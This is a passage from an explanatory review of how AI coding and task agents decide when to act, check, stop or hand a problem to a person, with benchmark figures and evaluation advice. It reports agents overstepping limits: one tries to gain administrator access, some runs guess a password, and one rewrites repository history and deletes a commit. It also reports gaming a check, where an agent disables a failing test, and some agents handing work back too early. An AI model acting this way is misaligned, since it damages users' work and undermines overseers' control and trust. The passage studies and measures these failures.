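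An agent that checks more may still miss the check it needs. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a code repository. It passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it verified more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it should have kept.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only after an external test detects a failure. Compared with the best fixed setting, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 76.1% to 83.0% and cut the cost by 8.7%. The method needs a reliable test and a chance to retry. An agent that pays refunds may have neither, so it has to choose how much to check before the first attempt.

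### Leaving early

An agent that is stuck can save steps by giving up. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to get agents to do this, using four open models in five text environments. One adds a prompt instruction allowing the agent to exit. The other asks the same model after every step whether the run should end.

They measured the benefit in redundant steps, meaning those after the agent last completed a new subgoal. They measured the harm as progress lost compared with a run that had no early exit:

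progress degradation = max(progress without exit − progress with exit, 0)

With Llama 3.1 70B in ALFWorld, the check after every step cut the average run from 19.0 steps to 13.4 and success from 76.1% to 70.2%. Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but some were severe. With Llama 3.1 8B in BabyAI, a grid world, the same check cut runs from 27.1 steps to 6.6 and success from 41.1% to 16.1%.

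Requiring both signals before an exit was safer in some settings. With this rule, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 80.6% of ALFWorld tasks and took 17.0 steps on average. Its average progress also rose, but the degradation measure was still 5.8 points because it counts only the tasks that went worse. Evaluators should also report the average change in progress.

### Continuing after the evidence is in

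*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that can't finish without outside help. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes solvable repair tasks and adds one of twelve obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent can't write to. For each run, a program finds the step at which the agent has seen enough to know what the obstacle requires.

By step 5 of one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen that its edit was denied, that an administrator owned the folder and that its attempt to change the permissions had failed. It kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out.

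Across eight models, agents facing a lasting obstacle collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used the whole budget. The agents continued even though they could end a run by submitting their work as unverified.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it. Budget exhaustion fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and calls made after there was sufficient evidence fell to 17.5. The share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after that point, such as guessing a password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Like the most successful FixedBench prompt, the tool gave agents an acceptable way to finish without completing the task.

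It also caused some agents to stop too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent submitted an empty patch even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a program that detected revealing combinations of errors and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. Handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs with a lasting obstacle. When a handover got the obstacle removed, the agent could continue, and its repair rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success rate on unobstructed tasks barely changed.

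### Evaluating a remedy fairly

A remedy can reduce early actions simply by making an agent act less. The test set therefore needs tasks in which acting is right and tasks in which it isn't:

| Task | Right behaviour | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A change is needed and the evidence is available | Collect the evidence, then act | Acting early, or never acting |
| No change is needed | Investigate and leave things alone | An unneeded change |
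| A decisive record is missing | Report what is missing | Acting on a guess, or searching until the budget runs out |
| A lookup fails once and then works | Retry, then act | Handing over too soon |

Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain partly addresses this by pairing nearly identical tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. An agent that chooses at random whether to act can't get both tasks right in more than 25% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same combined score, but Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have held back, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Evaluators should publish both rates, because the combined score hides important differences like this one.

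Before running any agent, the evaluator should write down the evidence each action requires. The evaluator should then run the same model in the same harness with and without the remedy, several times per task, and report early actions, wrongful inaction, task success and cost together. Early actions should be reported as a share of all runs that need a change, because counting only runs in which the agent tried to act leaves out agents that give up.

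Cost should include failed runs, the checker's calls, waiting time and questions to the user. When Sun and colleagues valued the user's time at the average US wage, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost in one of their comparisons. Testing against an agent that spends the same amount on extra attempts or longer reasoning also helps show whether the check itself produced the gain.

AMV-Guard's results on AppWorld show why one figure isn't enough. Wang and colleagues ran each policy 200 times, sometimes with outdated memories. These counts follow from their published percentages:

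| Policy | Harmful actions | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 36 | 71 | 0 |
| AMV-Guard | 15 | 56 | 2.09 |
| Run every check | 12 | 22 | 5.60 |

Compared with never checking, AMV-Guard prevented 21 harmful actions but completed 15 fewer tasks. Ignoring the overhead of the checks, that trade is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than about 0.7 times as bad as an unfinished task. Running every check prevented only three more harmful actions than AMV-Guard and completed 34 fewer tasks, so a harmful action would have to be more than 11 times as bad as an unfinished task to justify running them all. If evaluators publish these counts, readers can apply their own estimates of the damage.
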